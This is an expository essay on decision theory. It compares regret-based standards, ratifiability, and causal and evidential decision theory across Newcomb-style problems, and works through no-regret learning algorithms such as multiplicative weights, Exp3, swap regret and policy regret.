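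The traveller's case shows that a foreseen regret need not change an act's present value. When her deliberation settles, she has a 55.1% chance of staying, after which she would value staying at 0.1, and a 44.9% chance of fleeing, after which she would value staying at 9.9. The weighted average is 4.5, which is what staying is worth to her now. Desire Reflection therefore holds, because it averages over everything she might learn, including that she chose the other act. The strong version uses only the value she will place on staying if she stays. Causal decision theory can thus satisfy Desire Reflection and still break Piaf's maxim. Arntzenius concludes that the theory needs an extra requirement, while Joyce concludes that the maxim is too demanding.

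Joyce also asks whether the agent's regrets would be warranted, meaning that she would still have them if she knew all the relevant facts. In Murder Lesion, once her beliefs have settled, she thinks that regret about shooting has a 25% chance of being warranted and regret about refraining a 75% chance. She would lose 30 by mistakenly shooting and 10 by mistakenly refraining, so each act has an expected regret of 7.5.

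An obvious objection is that people who shoot average −16.7, while people who refrain get 0. Joyce accepts that shooting would be permissible even if nearly everyone who shot had the lesion. He suspects that the opposite intuition partly reflects a bias towards leaving things as they are. He observes that at least some people feel less comfortable about refraining if the despot is on his way to murder ten innocent people. This is suggestive, but Joyce offers it as an impression, not an experimental result. His deeper answer is the same one two-boxers give to the objection that one-boxers end up richer, so anyone who wasn't persuaded by it there will probably reject it here too.

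Wedgwood, a two-boxer, argues in *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem* that both causal decision theory and the demand for ratifiability are wrong. He discusses another of Egan's cases, in which the agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Pressing is worth −90 if she is a psychopath and 10 if she is not, and not pressing is worth 0. She is virtually certain that only a psychopath would press. Neither option is ratifiable, but Wedgwood finds it clear that she should not press. Joyce agrees that an agent can rationally choose something unratifiable.

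Avoiding instability altogether may require giving up the sure-thing principle, which seems plausible and which orthodox causal decision theory satisfies. The principle applies to two acts that are equally rational if some event does not happen, where the agent's choice has no influence on the event. It requires the agent to rank the acts as they would on the supposition that the event does happen. *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability* argues that, given minimal assumptions, the principle leads to unstable choices.

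Pruss is inclined to regard his case of two opaque boxes as a counterexample to his own principle. He suggests the weaker principle that learning one has *rationally* made a decision can never require one to regret it. The box case is consistent with this principle if neither choice is rational or irrational. The weaker principle still implies that one-boxing is not rational, but it no longer provides an argument for two-boxing.

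### What foreseen regret shows

An example by Anil Gupta, which Joyce discusses, suggests that avoiding regret can be a bad aim. An agent can smoke a cigar, a cigarette or nothing. People inclined to smoke cigars would be slightly better off with cigarettes, and vice versa, but both groups would be much worse off smoking nothing. People inclined to smoke nothing would be slightly worse off if they smoked, so smoking nothing is the only ratifiable option. Yet someone with a strong urge to smoke has good reason to think that abstaining would be terrible for her, and it would be foolish to abstain merely to escape a small regret.

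Foreseen regret thus seems mainly a sign that the agent's beliefs are unstable. It shows that her choice would be evidence about something that matters to her. That gives her good reason to deliberate further, or to look for a random device whose outcome the predictor cannot foresee. Foreseen regret counts against an act only when it makes the act look worse than an alternative before she chooses, as with the pepper. An evidential decision theorist needs no separate rule for this, because she already evaluates each act using the beliefs she would have on choosing it.

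Foreseeing no regret is not much of a reason to make a choice either. In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco (2023) asks what a causal decision theorist will think once she knows what she has done. If Death's forecasts are perfect, the traveller will be certain on arrival that the other city would have been better. A two-boxer expects the million less as she grows surer of her choice, but she never gets a reason to change it. Fusco also describes cases in which the agent will be glad of her choice whichever option she takes. In one, a very good predictor leaves $10 in Hoboken if it expects her to be there tonight, and $15 in Secaucus if it expects her there. Wherever she goes, she will be certain that she would have found nothing in the other town.

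Suppose she begins 75% confident that she will stay in Hoboken and that the money is there. She therefore expects $7.50 from staying and $3.75 from going to Secaucus, so on Skyrms's model she grows more confident of staying, stays and collects $10. Fusco would also let her take the bus to Secaucus, because by the time she arrived she would think that the better choice. Both choices are ratifiable, and neither leaves any regret about payoffs if the forecast is held fixed, but staying pays $5 less.

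## No-regret learning: what it guarantees and what it assumes

An agent who chooses only once has to foresee her regret, but one who faces the same options repeatedly can learn from it. The algorithms mentioned earlier, whose average regret shrinks towards zero even if an adversary picks the payoffs, provide the strongest case for regret as a standard. The main condition is that nothing in the learner's environment can predict which option she is about to draw.

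### External regret

Suppose there are N options and T rounds, and every payoff lies between 0 and 1. In round t the learner gives each option a probability pₜ(a), draws one option, and then sees what all of them paid. Her external regret is

R = maxₐ Σₜ rₜ(a) − Σₜ Σₐ pₜ(a) · rₜ(a).

The first term is the total payoff of the best fixed act, and the second is the learner's own total, averaged over her random draws. She is a no-regret learner if, for every possible sequence of payoffs, R/T shrinks to zero or below as T grows. This property is also called Hannan consistency, after James Hannan, who showed in 1957 that a learner can achieve it.

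Blum and Mansour, in *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria*, imagine a client who buys a learning algorithm and later complains that some simple alternative would have done much better. Low external regret protects the seller only if the client's alternative is to use one option throughout. No seller could promise low regret against every alternative, because an adversary could, in each round, give a payoff of 1 to the option the learner is least likely to choose and 0 to the rest. With two options, the learner would then average at most 1/2 a round, while the best sequence of choices would earn 1 a round.

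### The multiplicative-weights algorithm

The obvious strategy is to choose whichever option has the highest total payoff so far. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) gives an example in which this strategy earns nothing. The first option pays 0, 1, 0, 1, ... and the second pays 1/2, 0, 1, 0, 1, .... A learner who starts with the first option always switches to the leader just before it pays 0, although either option alone would have earned her about 1/2 per round.

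The multiplicative-weights algorithm, which dates from the 1990s, reacts more gently:

1. Give every option a weight of 1.
2. Choose each option with a probability equal to its share of the total weight.
3. After seeing the payoffs, multiply each option's weight by e^(η × its payoff), then go back to step 2.

The number η is the learning rate. Hartline works through four rounds with a very high rate, at which a payoff of 1 doubles an option's weight.

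| Round | Payoffs of the two options | Weights before the round | Probability of the first option | Learner's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 and 0 | 2 and 1 | 2/3 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0 and 1 | 4 and 1 | 4/5 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0 and 1 | 4 and 2 | 2/3 | 0.33 |

The learner expects 1.7 in total. Either option alone would have earned 2, so her regret is 0.3.

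To prove that regret stays low in general, one follows the total weight, which starts at N. Let G* be the total payoff of the best option and G the learner's expected total. At the end, the best option alone has a weight of e^(ηG*), so the total weight is at least that large. But the total weight cannot grow much unless the learner is earning something too. In round t it grows by a factor of

Σₐ pₜ(a) · e^(η·rₜ(a)).

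If gₜ is the learner's expected payoff in that round, a standard inequality called Hoeffding's lemma says that this factor is at most e^(ηgₜ + η²/8). Multiplying over all the rounds gives

e^(ηG*) ≤ N · e^(ηG + Tη²/8).

Now take logarithms and divide by η:

G* − G ≤ (ln N)/η + Tη/8.

The left-hand side is the learner's regret. A higher η lets her find a good option sooner, which reduces the first term, but it also makes her overreact to noise, which increases the second. The bound is smallest at η = √(8 ln N / T), where it equals √((T/2) ln N). Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's 2006 textbook has the theorem in this form, and *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates it for payoffs on a wider scale.

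With two options and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.024, so a payoff of 1 increases an option's weight by about 2.4%. The learner's regret is at most √(5,000 × 0.693), or about 59, which is 0.006 a round. The bound grows slowly as options are added, reaching only 186 with 1,000 options.

No algorithm can do much better. Suppose a fair coin decides in each round which of two options pays 1 and which pays 0. Any learner then expects to earn 5,000 over 10,000 rounds, but the option that turns out better by luck earns about 5,040 on average, so no algorithm can guarantee a regret below about 40. A learner who does not know T in advance can lower η over time. For this case, *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi* (Chernov, 2010) proves a bound of √(T ln N), or about 83 in this example.

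### Seeing only the chosen option's payoff

A driver knows how long her own route to work took, but usually not how long the others would have taken. A learner in this position can estimate the payoffs she did not see. For the option she chose, she records its payoff divided by the probability of choosing it, and for every other option she records zero. If an option has a payoff of 0.5 and she chooses it 10% of the time, she records 5 in a tenth of the rounds and 0 in the rest, which averages to the correct 0.5. She then applies multiplicative weights to these estimates. Because options she rarely chooses produce very large estimates, she also chooses uniformly at random in a small share of rounds.

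This is roughly the Exp3 algorithm. Hartline quotes a regret bound for it of 2.63 × √(TN ln N), which is about 310 in the example above, or 0.031 a round. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) compares the usual rates with and without full information, which differ by a factor of √N. With a hundred options, the learner's regret may be about ten times as large without full information as with it.

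The random rounds also show a disadvantage of having no prior. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, points out that an agent who maximises expected utility over a prior automatically explores as much as she considers worthwhile, whereas someone has to design a regret minimiser's exploration by hand. And although Exp3 needs no information about counterfactual rewards, its guarantee is still about them, so the learner can be confident that her regret is low but can no longer calculate it from her records.

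### Swap regret and correlated equilibrium

External regret takes no account of when the learner chose each option. An investor may have done as well overall as any single share, and still have lost money by buying IBM on exactly the days when she should have bought Microsoft. Swap regret measures such losses. It is the most the learner could have gained by replacing each option, wherever she used it, with some other option:

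R(swap) = Σₐ max_b Σₜ pₜ(a) · [rₜ(b) − rₜ(a)].

This is never less than external regret and can be far greater. Hartline describes a game in which an opponent exploits the difference. The learner's payoffs in one version of the game, some of them negative for simplicity, are as follows.

| | Each of the first 5,000 rounds | Each of the last 5,000 rounds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.1 | −1 | −4,500 |
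| Middle | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Right | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A learner who relies on total payoffs, as multiplicative weights does, plays Left for about 5,500 rounds, until Left's total payoff has fallen back to zero. She then moves to Right, because Middle needs the whole second half to make up its early losses. She ends with about zero, the same as the best fixed act, so her external regret is negligible. Yet Middle would have given her 1 in each of the 4,500 or so rounds in which she played Right. Her opponent planned this, and gains 2 in each of those rounds. The opponent would have earned nothing by committing to a fixed strategy that the learner could respond to. A learner with low swap regret would have moved to Middle much sooner.

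Ratifiability involves a check similar to the one for regret, but made before the choice instead of afterwards. A habitual one-boxer fails both checks when the contents of the boxes are held fixed.

Swap regret matters in game theory because of its link to correlated equilibrium. A mediator draws a combination of moves from a known distribution and privately tells each player her own move. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying when the others obey. Blum and Mansour prove that if every player's swap regret is at most R after T rounds, the distribution of their joint moves over those rounds is approximately a correlated equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than R/T per round on average by disobeying. Low external regret leads only to a weaker condition, in which no player would gain by committing to one move before hearing the mediator's advice.

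They also show how to turn any algorithm with low external regret into one with low swap regret. The learner runs a separate copy of the algorithm for each option, and each copy handles the occasions when she uses that option. Peng and Rubinstein (2023), in *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria*, later found a method that reaches a fixed target of average swap regret in exponentially fewer rounds when there are many options.

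### Why no-regret learners defect

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In one version, each gets 2/3 if both cooperate and 1/3 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator gets 0. A player gets 1/3 more by defecting, whatever the other player does.

If they play repeatedly, each round in which a learner cooperates adds exactly 1/3 to her external regret, because defecting is always the best fixed act. With multiplicative weights, her regret over 10,000 rounds is at most 59, so on average she cooperates no more than 177 times, whatever her opponent does. Even if he copies her previous move, so that steady cooperation would earn her 2/3 a round, the algorithm updates only on the extra 1/3 that defecting was worth in the round just played. Two such learners end up with about 1/3 each a round.

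In games with more options, low external regret does not always stop a learner from using dominated options, but Blum and Mansour prove that low swap regret limits how often she uses them. If an option is worse than some alternative by at least ε whatever the other players do, a learner with swap regret R over T rounds can use it in at most a share R/(εT) of those rounds.

Okumura (2026), in *Robust Learning with Private Information*, repeats the economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine's warning that responding well to an opponent's past actions is different from influencing what he will do. In Okumura's model, a seller who adapts his prices to a no-regret buyer's purchases can eventually take almost all her gains from the trade.

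### When the predictor foresees the draw

The guarantees depend on what the environment can react to. Lee and colleagues allow an adversary to react to all the learner's past choices but not her current one. In Blum and Mansour's model, the adversary may even know the probabilities she is about to use. The bound therefore holds against a predictor that reads her policy, but not against one that foresees her draw. The proof needs each round's payoffs to stay the same whichever option she draws, because otherwise Σₐ pₜ(a) · rₜ(a) is not her expected payoff.

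Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example they call the simplified adversarial offer. The first option pays 1/2. The second pays 1 if the agent's program, run on this same problem, picks the first option, and 0 otherwise.

| The program picks | First option pays | Second option pays | Agent gets | Regret for the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First option | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
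| Second option | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

A deterministic agent has a regret of 1/2 in every round, whatever it does. Its external regret can be lower, because the benchmark is a single fixed act, while the best alternative may differ from round to round. If the agent alternates between the options, its payoff averages 1/4, and either option alone would have averaged 1/2. The difference, 1/4 a round, is the lowest external regret that a deterministic agent can achieve here, and it does not shrink with time.

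Deterministic learners in general have a similar problem. Anyone who knows the learner's program can work out its choices and write down, before play begins, a list of payoffs that gives 0 to each option it will choose and 1 to the others. A deterministic learner can still have a weaker guarantee. Blum and Mansour show that if each of N options either succeeds or fails in each round, a learner that always chooses an option with the fewest failures so far has at most N times as many failures as the best option, plus N − 1. When the better of two options fails 100 times, the learner fails at most 201 times. This guarantee is useful if some option almost always succeeds, but not if the best one fails half the time.

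The offer is also a problem for expected-utility theory. Suppose an agent always takes the better option and knows every logical consequence of her beliefs, including what her own program will do. If she knows she will take the first option, the second is worth 1, so she should take the second, but if she knows she will take the second, it is worth nothing, so she should take the first. Neither choice is ratifiable, and Oesterheld and colleagues conclude that no such agent can follow the standard theory here.

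Now suppose the agent chooses by tossing a fair coin, and the predictor has to toss its own coin when it runs her program. The second option then pays 1 in half the rounds, however her coin lands. Both options and her mixture therefore pay 1/2 on average, so her expected regret is zero. Multiplicative weights would lead her towards this mixture, because whenever she favours the first option, the second pays more often and gains weight. (She would earn slightly more, 0.5625 a round, by choosing the first option 75% of the time, but with some regret.) But if the predictor can foresee her coin, the second option pays nothing whenever she takes it. She then averages 1/4 a round, and her external regret is again 1/4 a round.

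### Whether rationality may depend on hidden randomness

In practice, the assumption of hidden randomness is mild for computers, since cryptography relies on the same kind of secrecy. Randomness also helps a learner make fair comparisons. To find out which of two strategies is better, she has to try both on similar problems. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that, for any deterministic rule for when to try each strategy, some sequence of problems makes the comparison misleading. Choosing at random avoids this, which is also why medical researchers assign patients to treatments at random.

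Oesterheld and colleagues nevertheless object to a theory that *requires* rational agents to randomise. They think a theory of choice should assume as little as possible about the problems an agent may face, and they can imagine agents that cannot randomise without a predictor foreseeing the result. Armendt's warning against solving a decision problem by giving the agent extra options also seems to apply here.

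This looks like a good objection to no-regret learning as a definition of rationality, though a much weaker one to its use in designing algorithms. Some responses to the adversarial offer are clearly better than others, and external regret does not pick them out. This is a problem even if, as a defender might reply, nobody is at fault for having high regret in the offer because nobody can have low regret there without hidden randomness. An agent who always takes the first option earns 1/2 a round and one who always takes the second earns nothing, yet both have an external regret of 1/2 a round. An agent who alternates has a lower regret, 1/4 a round, but earns only 1/4 a round, which is less than the first agent earns.

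## When the lowest regret brings the lowest reward

In the adversarial offer, an agent without hidden randomness cannot reduce her regret to zero. The regret standard faces a different difficulty in cases where she can reach zero regret only by earning as little as possible. Oesterheld and colleagues construct such a case, which they describe as a version of Newcomb's problem.

### A Newcomb problem with adjustable probabilities

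An agent takes option 1 with probability p and option 2 otherwise. Both payoffs depend on p, but not on which option comes up:

Option 1 pays 1/4 + p/2

Option 2 pays 1/4 + p/2 + p/4

Option 1 corresponds to one-boxing. The likelier she is to take it, the more both options pay, but option 2 always pays p/4 more. She gets 1/4 + p/2 in any case and the extra p/4 only when she takes option 2, so her expected reward is

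1/4 + p/2 + (1 − p)p/4.

As p increases, this rises at a rate of 3/4 − p/2, which is positive all the way from 0 to 1. She therefore earns most by always taking option 1. Her regret comes entirely from taking option 1 and missing the extra p/4. She does this with probability p, so her expected regret is

p × p/4 = p²/4,

which also rises with p.

| p | Option 1 pays | Option 2 pays | Expected reward | Expected regret | Competitive ratio |
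|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 | 1.11 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.33 |

An agent who minimises regret never takes option 1. She earns 0.25, which is less than she would earn with any other value of p, when she could have earned 0.75.

The last column shows a measure that researchers use for online algorithms. The competitive ratio divides what the best option pays by what the agent gets, so a perfect score is 1. Here it equals

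(1/4 + 3p/4) / (1/4 + p/2 + (1 − p)p/4),

which rises steadily from 1 to 4/3. Dividing instead of subtracting makes no difference, because both measures compare the agent with an option she did not take, and she can improve her score by making that option worth less. Oesterheld and colleagues object that she gives up real reward for nothing else.

Repeating the choice does not help. If she takes option 1 with probability pₜ in round t, option 2 is the best fixed act and her external regret is Σₜ pₜ²/4. Her average regret shrinks to zero only if she almost stops taking option 1, so every no-regret learner ends up with an average reward of 0.25 a round, while an agent who always takes option 1 gets 0.75. Multiplicative weights keeps regret below 59 over 10,000 rounds, and no learner with so little regret can average more than about 0.36 a round here.

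Oesterheld and colleagues also describe a variant without the extra p/4, in which both options pay 1/4 + p/2. Since the options always pay the same, every learner is a no-regret learner, including one who never takes option 1 and earns 0.25 a round. Oesterheld and colleagues consider it clearly optimal to always take option 1 (p = 1), which earns 0.75 a round.

### An option best used sparingly

Some options pay well only if the agent rarely takes them. Oesterheld and colleagues mention this possibility without working through an example, but the adversarial offer easily provides one. Let the safe option pay 1/2 and the risky option 1 − p, where p is now the probability of taking the risky option. The expected reward is

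p(1 − p) + (1 − p)/2 = 1/2 + p/2 − p².

The agent's reward is highest at p = 1/4, where she earns 0.5625. But the risky option is then worth 0.75, so her regret is 0.1875. Her regret is zero only at p = 1/2, where both options and any mixture of them are worth 0.5.

She cannot escape this by varying p from round to round. The average of her shortfall against always playing safe and her shortfall against always taking the risk is Σₜ (pₜ − 1/2)². External regret is the larger of the two shortfalls, so it is at least their average. A no-regret learner must therefore keep p close to 1/2 in nearly every round, and her average reward falls to 0.5.

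The regret minimiser is like an angler with a private pond who goes fishing whenever she expects the catch to be worth more than a day at home. Each trip leaves fewer fish for her other trips, but she considers only the current stock, so she keeps fishing until a day's fishing is worth the same as a day at home. She would do better to stop sooner. Regret has the same flaw, because it compares the two options at the current value of p and leaves out how a change in p would affect their payoffs.

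### The argument against the regret standard

The Newcomb variant provides an argument with four premises:

1. The agent wants only reward, and can choose any p from 0 to 1.
2. She knows that agents with p = 1 earn 0.75 on average and agents with p = 0 earn 0.25.
3. If an agent wants only reward, a standard of rational choice should not rank one policy above another when she knows that agents who follow it earn less.
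4. Regret ranks p = 0 above p = 1.

It follows that regret is not a standard of rational choice. An evidential decision theorist can accept every premise. The fourth premise is simple arithmetic if we calculate regret with the payoffs held fixed, though a defender of regret could reject it by defining regret differently.

Causal decision theorists will reject the third premise if a predictor has set the payoffs in advance. Suppose it forecast yesterday that the agent would take option 1 with probability f. Today option 1 pays 1/4 + f/2 and option 2 pays f/4 more, and she can no longer change either amount. Option 2 therefore pays at least as much as option 1, whatever f is. Agents with p = 1 earn more because the predictor rewarded a disposition they had yesterday, but they gain nothing by acting on it now.

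### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers have long taunted two-boxers with the third premise, asking, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Lewis replied in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million. There was no million in front of them, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He preferred to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, since one-boxing does not cause the reward.

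Lewis hoped both sides could at least agree that a good enough predictor can always make irrationality pay, whatever rationality turns out to be. He reluctantly concluded that one-boxers need not agree, and called the result a standoff. A predictor might leave a million for anyone it expects to choose irrationally by the standards of evidential decision theory. But once the agent believes this, the choice that brings the million has the higher evidential expected utility, so it is not irrational by those standards, and the story contradicts itself. Two-boxers know in advance that the predictor will reward what they consider irrational, a position one-boxers can never be in.

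Wells sets out the taunt more carefully in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*. It would be circular to assume that a rational act is one whose performers earn most on average, because that average is evidential expected utility. He therefore treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation. One-boxers end up richer, and the best explanation is supposedly that they choose rationally.

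Two-boxers accept that one-boxers end up richer but reject this explanation. Wells supports them with a variant in which an observer fills the opaque box if the agent has blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box every month and usually gets $1,000,000. Green, who doesn't, takes both and usually gets $1,000. Blue is richer only because the observer favours blue eyes, and leaves $1,000 behind each time. Wells thinks the one-boxer's brain plays the same role as Blue's eyes if Newcomb's predictor works from a brain scan.

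A one-boxer can reply that in Newcomb's problem, the agent's choice is her best evidence about what is in the box. Blue, however, already knows the colour of her eyes, so her choice gives her no further evidence about the money, and evidential decision theory recommends taking both boxes. The eye-colour case shows that wealth is not always a sign of rationality, but wealth could still be a sign of it in Newcomb's problem.

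The claim that two-boxers had no opportunity to get rich has also been disputed. In a Frankfurt case, someone does something by her own choice, but a bystander would have made her do it if she had been about to choose differently. Philosophers who use these cases usually hold that she had no opportunity to do otherwise. Ahmed (2019) argues in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* that anyone who accepts this view cannot defend two-boxers by saying that they had no opportunity to earn more.

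### Wealth received and wealth created

A two-boxer can still think that rationality is connected to getting rich. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow develops this idea in a dialogue between Erica, who one-boxes, and Chloe, who two-boxes. Chloe wants to judge a choice by the wealth it creates, as one would judge an heir's investments by how much they added to the fortune, not by its size. For each option, she works out how much more the alternative would have brought her on average, given the beliefs she would have after choosing that option. This is the option's loss, and she calls a choice irrational if the alternative has a lower one. By this measure, one-boxing loses $1,000 and two-boxing gains $1,000.

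Chloe's measure closely resembles expected regret, except that it is negative when the choice beats the alternative. It gives causal decision theorists a positive reason to care about something like regret. In the Newcomb variant, an agent certain to take option 1 squanders 0.25, while an agent certain to take option 2 squanders nothing.

Gallow acknowledges that minimising regret can mean earning less. Suppose envelope Y holds $20, and envelope X holds $100 if a predictor expected the agent to take Y, and is otherwise empty. The predictor is right 90% of the time. If Chloe takes X, she gets $10 on average but would have got $20 from Y, so she squanders $10. If she takes Y, she gets $20 but could have expected $90 from X, so she squanders $70. Her rule therefore requires her to take X and earn half as much as Erica, who takes Y. Chloe accepts this because Erica had far more money available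 and wasted more of it.

This seems harder to accept than two-boxing. A two-boxer gets $1,000 more than she would by one-boxing, whatever the predictor did, but X is worse than Y if the predictor expected Chloe to take X. To defend X, she has to claim that waste matters more than income, and someone who wants only money has little reason to agree.

### Cases where the other side is richer

The taunt "Why ain'cha rich?" treats wealth as a sign of rationality. Arntzenius dismissed it because evidential decision theorists sometimes end up poorer than their opponents. His example was the baseball bets described earlier, in which Mary hears whether she will win, bets on the Red Sox every time, and loses money overall. In *Arntzenius on 'Why ain'cha rich?'*, Price and Ahmed object that the example is subtly incoherent and averages over the wrong population of acts.

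Wells agrees that it fails, because evidential decision theory does not recommend a bet that Mary expects to do worse, either before or after the announcement. Before the announcement, she expects to do better by betting on the Yankees, and the theory does not yet recommend anything else. Afterwards, she should expect the Red Sox bet to do better, because among people who have heard the same announcement, Red Sox backers always end up $1 ahead of Yankees backers.

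A causal decision theorist who understands her own habits cannot always bet on the Yankees either. If she learns that she will lose her bet, the Yankees will win only if she bets against them. Betting on them then looks better only while she thinks there is less than a one-in-three chance that she will bet on them.

Wells's own example gives everyone the same opportunities. A fair coin decides whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The agent may take the box for nothing or pay $3,000 for the same box, so paying is plainly foolish. A predictor has forecast whether she will pay, and then controls a light:

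- If the box holds the cheque and the predictor expects her not to pay, the light is on.
- If the box holds the bill and the predictor expects her to pay, the light is off.
- In the other two cases, the predictor tosses a coin to decide.

The agent may look at the light before choosing, or spend $2,000 to avoid seeing it. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, an evidential decision theorist who sees the light on values paying at about $2,900 and not paying at about $2,700. If she sees it off, she values them at about −$3,700 and −$3,900. She would therefore pay the $3,000 either way. Knowing this, she spends $2,000 to avoid seeing the light, takes the box without paying the $3,000, and loses $1,000 on average. A causal decision theorist looks at the light, takes the box without paying the $3,000, and gains $1,000 on average.

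One might blame the evidential decision theorist's losses on her inability to commit in advance to looking and then not paying. Wells answers that causal decision theorists cannot commit in advance either, and they still do better. Arif Ahmed, a leading defender of evidential decision theory, replies in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* that the example can generate four different decision problems, and that evidential decision theorists do at least as well as causal decision theorists in each. According to Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, Ahmed objects that the two agents do not face the same choice at the start, because they expect to act differently later. Weatherson responds that the same is true of Newcomb's problem, where one-boxers expect a full box and two-boxers expect an empty one.

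Weatherson adds an example meant to avoid Ahmed's complaint. An agent alone sees how a fair coin lands, then announces "Up" or "Down". A predictor who has foreseen her plan for each result tries to guess the result from her announcement. After heads, Up pays 40 if the predictor guesses correctly and 400 if it does not, while Down pays nothing, so everyone announces Up. After tails, an evidential decision theorist announces Down, because it brings her 44 and she could expect only 34 from Up. But her announcements now reveal how the coin landed, so she never collects the 400, and she averages 42. An agent who follows Gallow's version of causal decision theory always announces Up, so the predictor can only guess at random, and she averages 127.

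The evidential decision theorist would come out ahead if the prize were below 60 instead of 400. But the size of that prize doesn't affect what to do after tails, the only point where the two theories disagree. Weatherson argues only that supporters of evidential decision theory cannot consistently appeal to riches, not that the theory is false.

This weakens the case for evidential decision theory more than it strengthens the case for regret minimisation. The third premise compares policies within a single problem, so someone can accept it without believing that evidential decision theorists will be richest in every problem. Greene (2018) takes roughly this position in *Success-First Decision Theories*. He thinks the wealth of one-boxers does not vindicate evidential decision theory, because evidential decision theorists who can see the contents first take both boxes and usually miss the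 million.

Greene nevertheless wants a closer link between rationality and success. He compares decision theory to an experiment in which one has to decide what to vary. If one varies the act and holds fixed everything the act does not cause, two-boxing earns $1,000 more. If one varies the agent's whole decision theory, the forecast changes with it, and agents whose theories recommend one-boxing earn far more. He also denies that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality, since it rewards anyone it expects to one-box, for whatever reason. In his view, two-boxers who judge acts one at a time should accept that rational agents end up poorer.

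### When the agent sets her own probabilities

Two-boxers can accept this result in Newcomb's problem because the prediction comes before the choice. The payoffs in Oesterheld and colleagues' formula depend on the actual probability with which the agent takes option 1, not on an earlier forecast.

Suppose she sets p on a random device. The environment reads the setting and fixes the payoffs, and the device then chooses for her. Setting p now causes the payoffs, and p = 1 has the best expected consequences. A causal decision theorist therefore has no objection to the third premise here and, like an evidential decision theorist, will choose p = 1. She will also choose p = 1 in the variant with equal payoffs, and p = 1/4 in the one with the risky option. Regret is still lowest at p = 0 in the first problem, the same for every p in the second, and lowest at p = 1/2 in the third. It compares her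 with someone who set the device in the same way and then secretly overrode it, which she cannot do.

If the predictor forecast the setting before she touched the device, the causal reply works as well as it does in Newcomb's problem, because choosing probabilities can't influence a forecast that already exists. In the Newcomb variant, she should set p = 0 whatever the forecast was. When the two options pay the same, every setting is equally good by causal standards, so regret minimisation is correct to treat them as equal. With the risky option, an agent who settles on p = 1/4 will believe that the predictor foresaw this and that the risky option is worth 0.75, so she would rather choose that option with certainty. Only p = 1/2 is ratifiable, although it earns less than p = 1/4, just as the traveller in Damascus had a ratifiable mixture that was not quite her best one.

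Mixing raises a further problem if the predictor can foresee the draw. In the game with the envelopes, Chloe considers taking X seven-eighths of the time, which would leave X with a 20% chance of holding the $100. If the predictor knows only her probabilities, each envelope has an expected value of $20 and she has no expected regret. If it foresees which envelope she will take, she averages $11.25, while Erica gets $20 every time by taking Y. Chloe can't then defend her choice by saying that she did as well as anyone could have done with the same envelopes, because, as Erica points out, that would be true only if the predictor could not foresee her draws.

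Timing also matters for learning algorithms. Someone who chooses an algorithm before a predictor reads its code can influence the payoffs, so in the Newcomb variant she has a causal reason to choose one that always takes option 1 over a no-regret algorithm. Greene's test of decision theories has a similar limit. If the predictor made its forecast before the agent was born, varying her decision theory no longer changes what she is offered. Greene thinks that any experiment that lets the forecast vary would measure whatever produced her rather than her own rationality.

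## Comparing policies instead of acts

External regret compares how the agent did with how she would have done had she acted differently while the environment still responded to her actual actions. A natural fix is to let the environment respond to the alternative actions instead. Arora and colleagues proposed such a measure and called it policy regret.

### Two definitions and one predictor

Write rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) for the reward in round t, which may depend on every act up to that round. In such an environment, the external regret of a learner who plays a₁, a₂ and so on is

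maxₐ Σₜ rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, a) − Σₜ rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ),

and her policy regret is

maxₐ Σₜ rₜ(a, …, a) − Σₜ rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ).

External regret and policy regret both subtract the learner's reward from the reward an alternative act would have earned, but they calculate the alternative's reward differently. External regret uses the history of acts the learner actually chose, while policy regret uses the history the alternative would have produced. The policies compared here are the simplest ones, which repeat the same act in every round. If rewards depend only on the current act, the two measures are equal.

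They give different results with the predictor that fills the opaque box if and only if the agent one-boxed in the previous round. These are the averages per round, ignoring the first.

| Behaviour | Reward | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always two-boxing | $1,000 | $0 | $999,000 |
| Alternating | $500,500 | $500 | $499,500 |
| Always one-boxing | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $0 |

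If the agent one-boxes in a share f of the rounds, her average reward is $1,000 + $999,000 × f. Per round, her external regret is $1,000 × f and her policy regret is $999,000 × (1 − f), so no learner can bring both to zero. Causal decision theorists, who one-box against this predictor until the last round, can favour policy regret as the standard here.

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* states a general theorem that the two goals can be incompatible, but the example it relies on has a gap. A learner gets 1/2 for repeating an act she used in both of the last two rounds, 1 for switching away from it, and 0 if her last two acts differed. Sticking to one act averages 1/2 and has high external regret, as the paper intends. But repeating the pattern A, A, B, B also averages 1/2, and its external regret is negative. The theorem still holds, because the Newcomb predictor above is enough to prove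 it.

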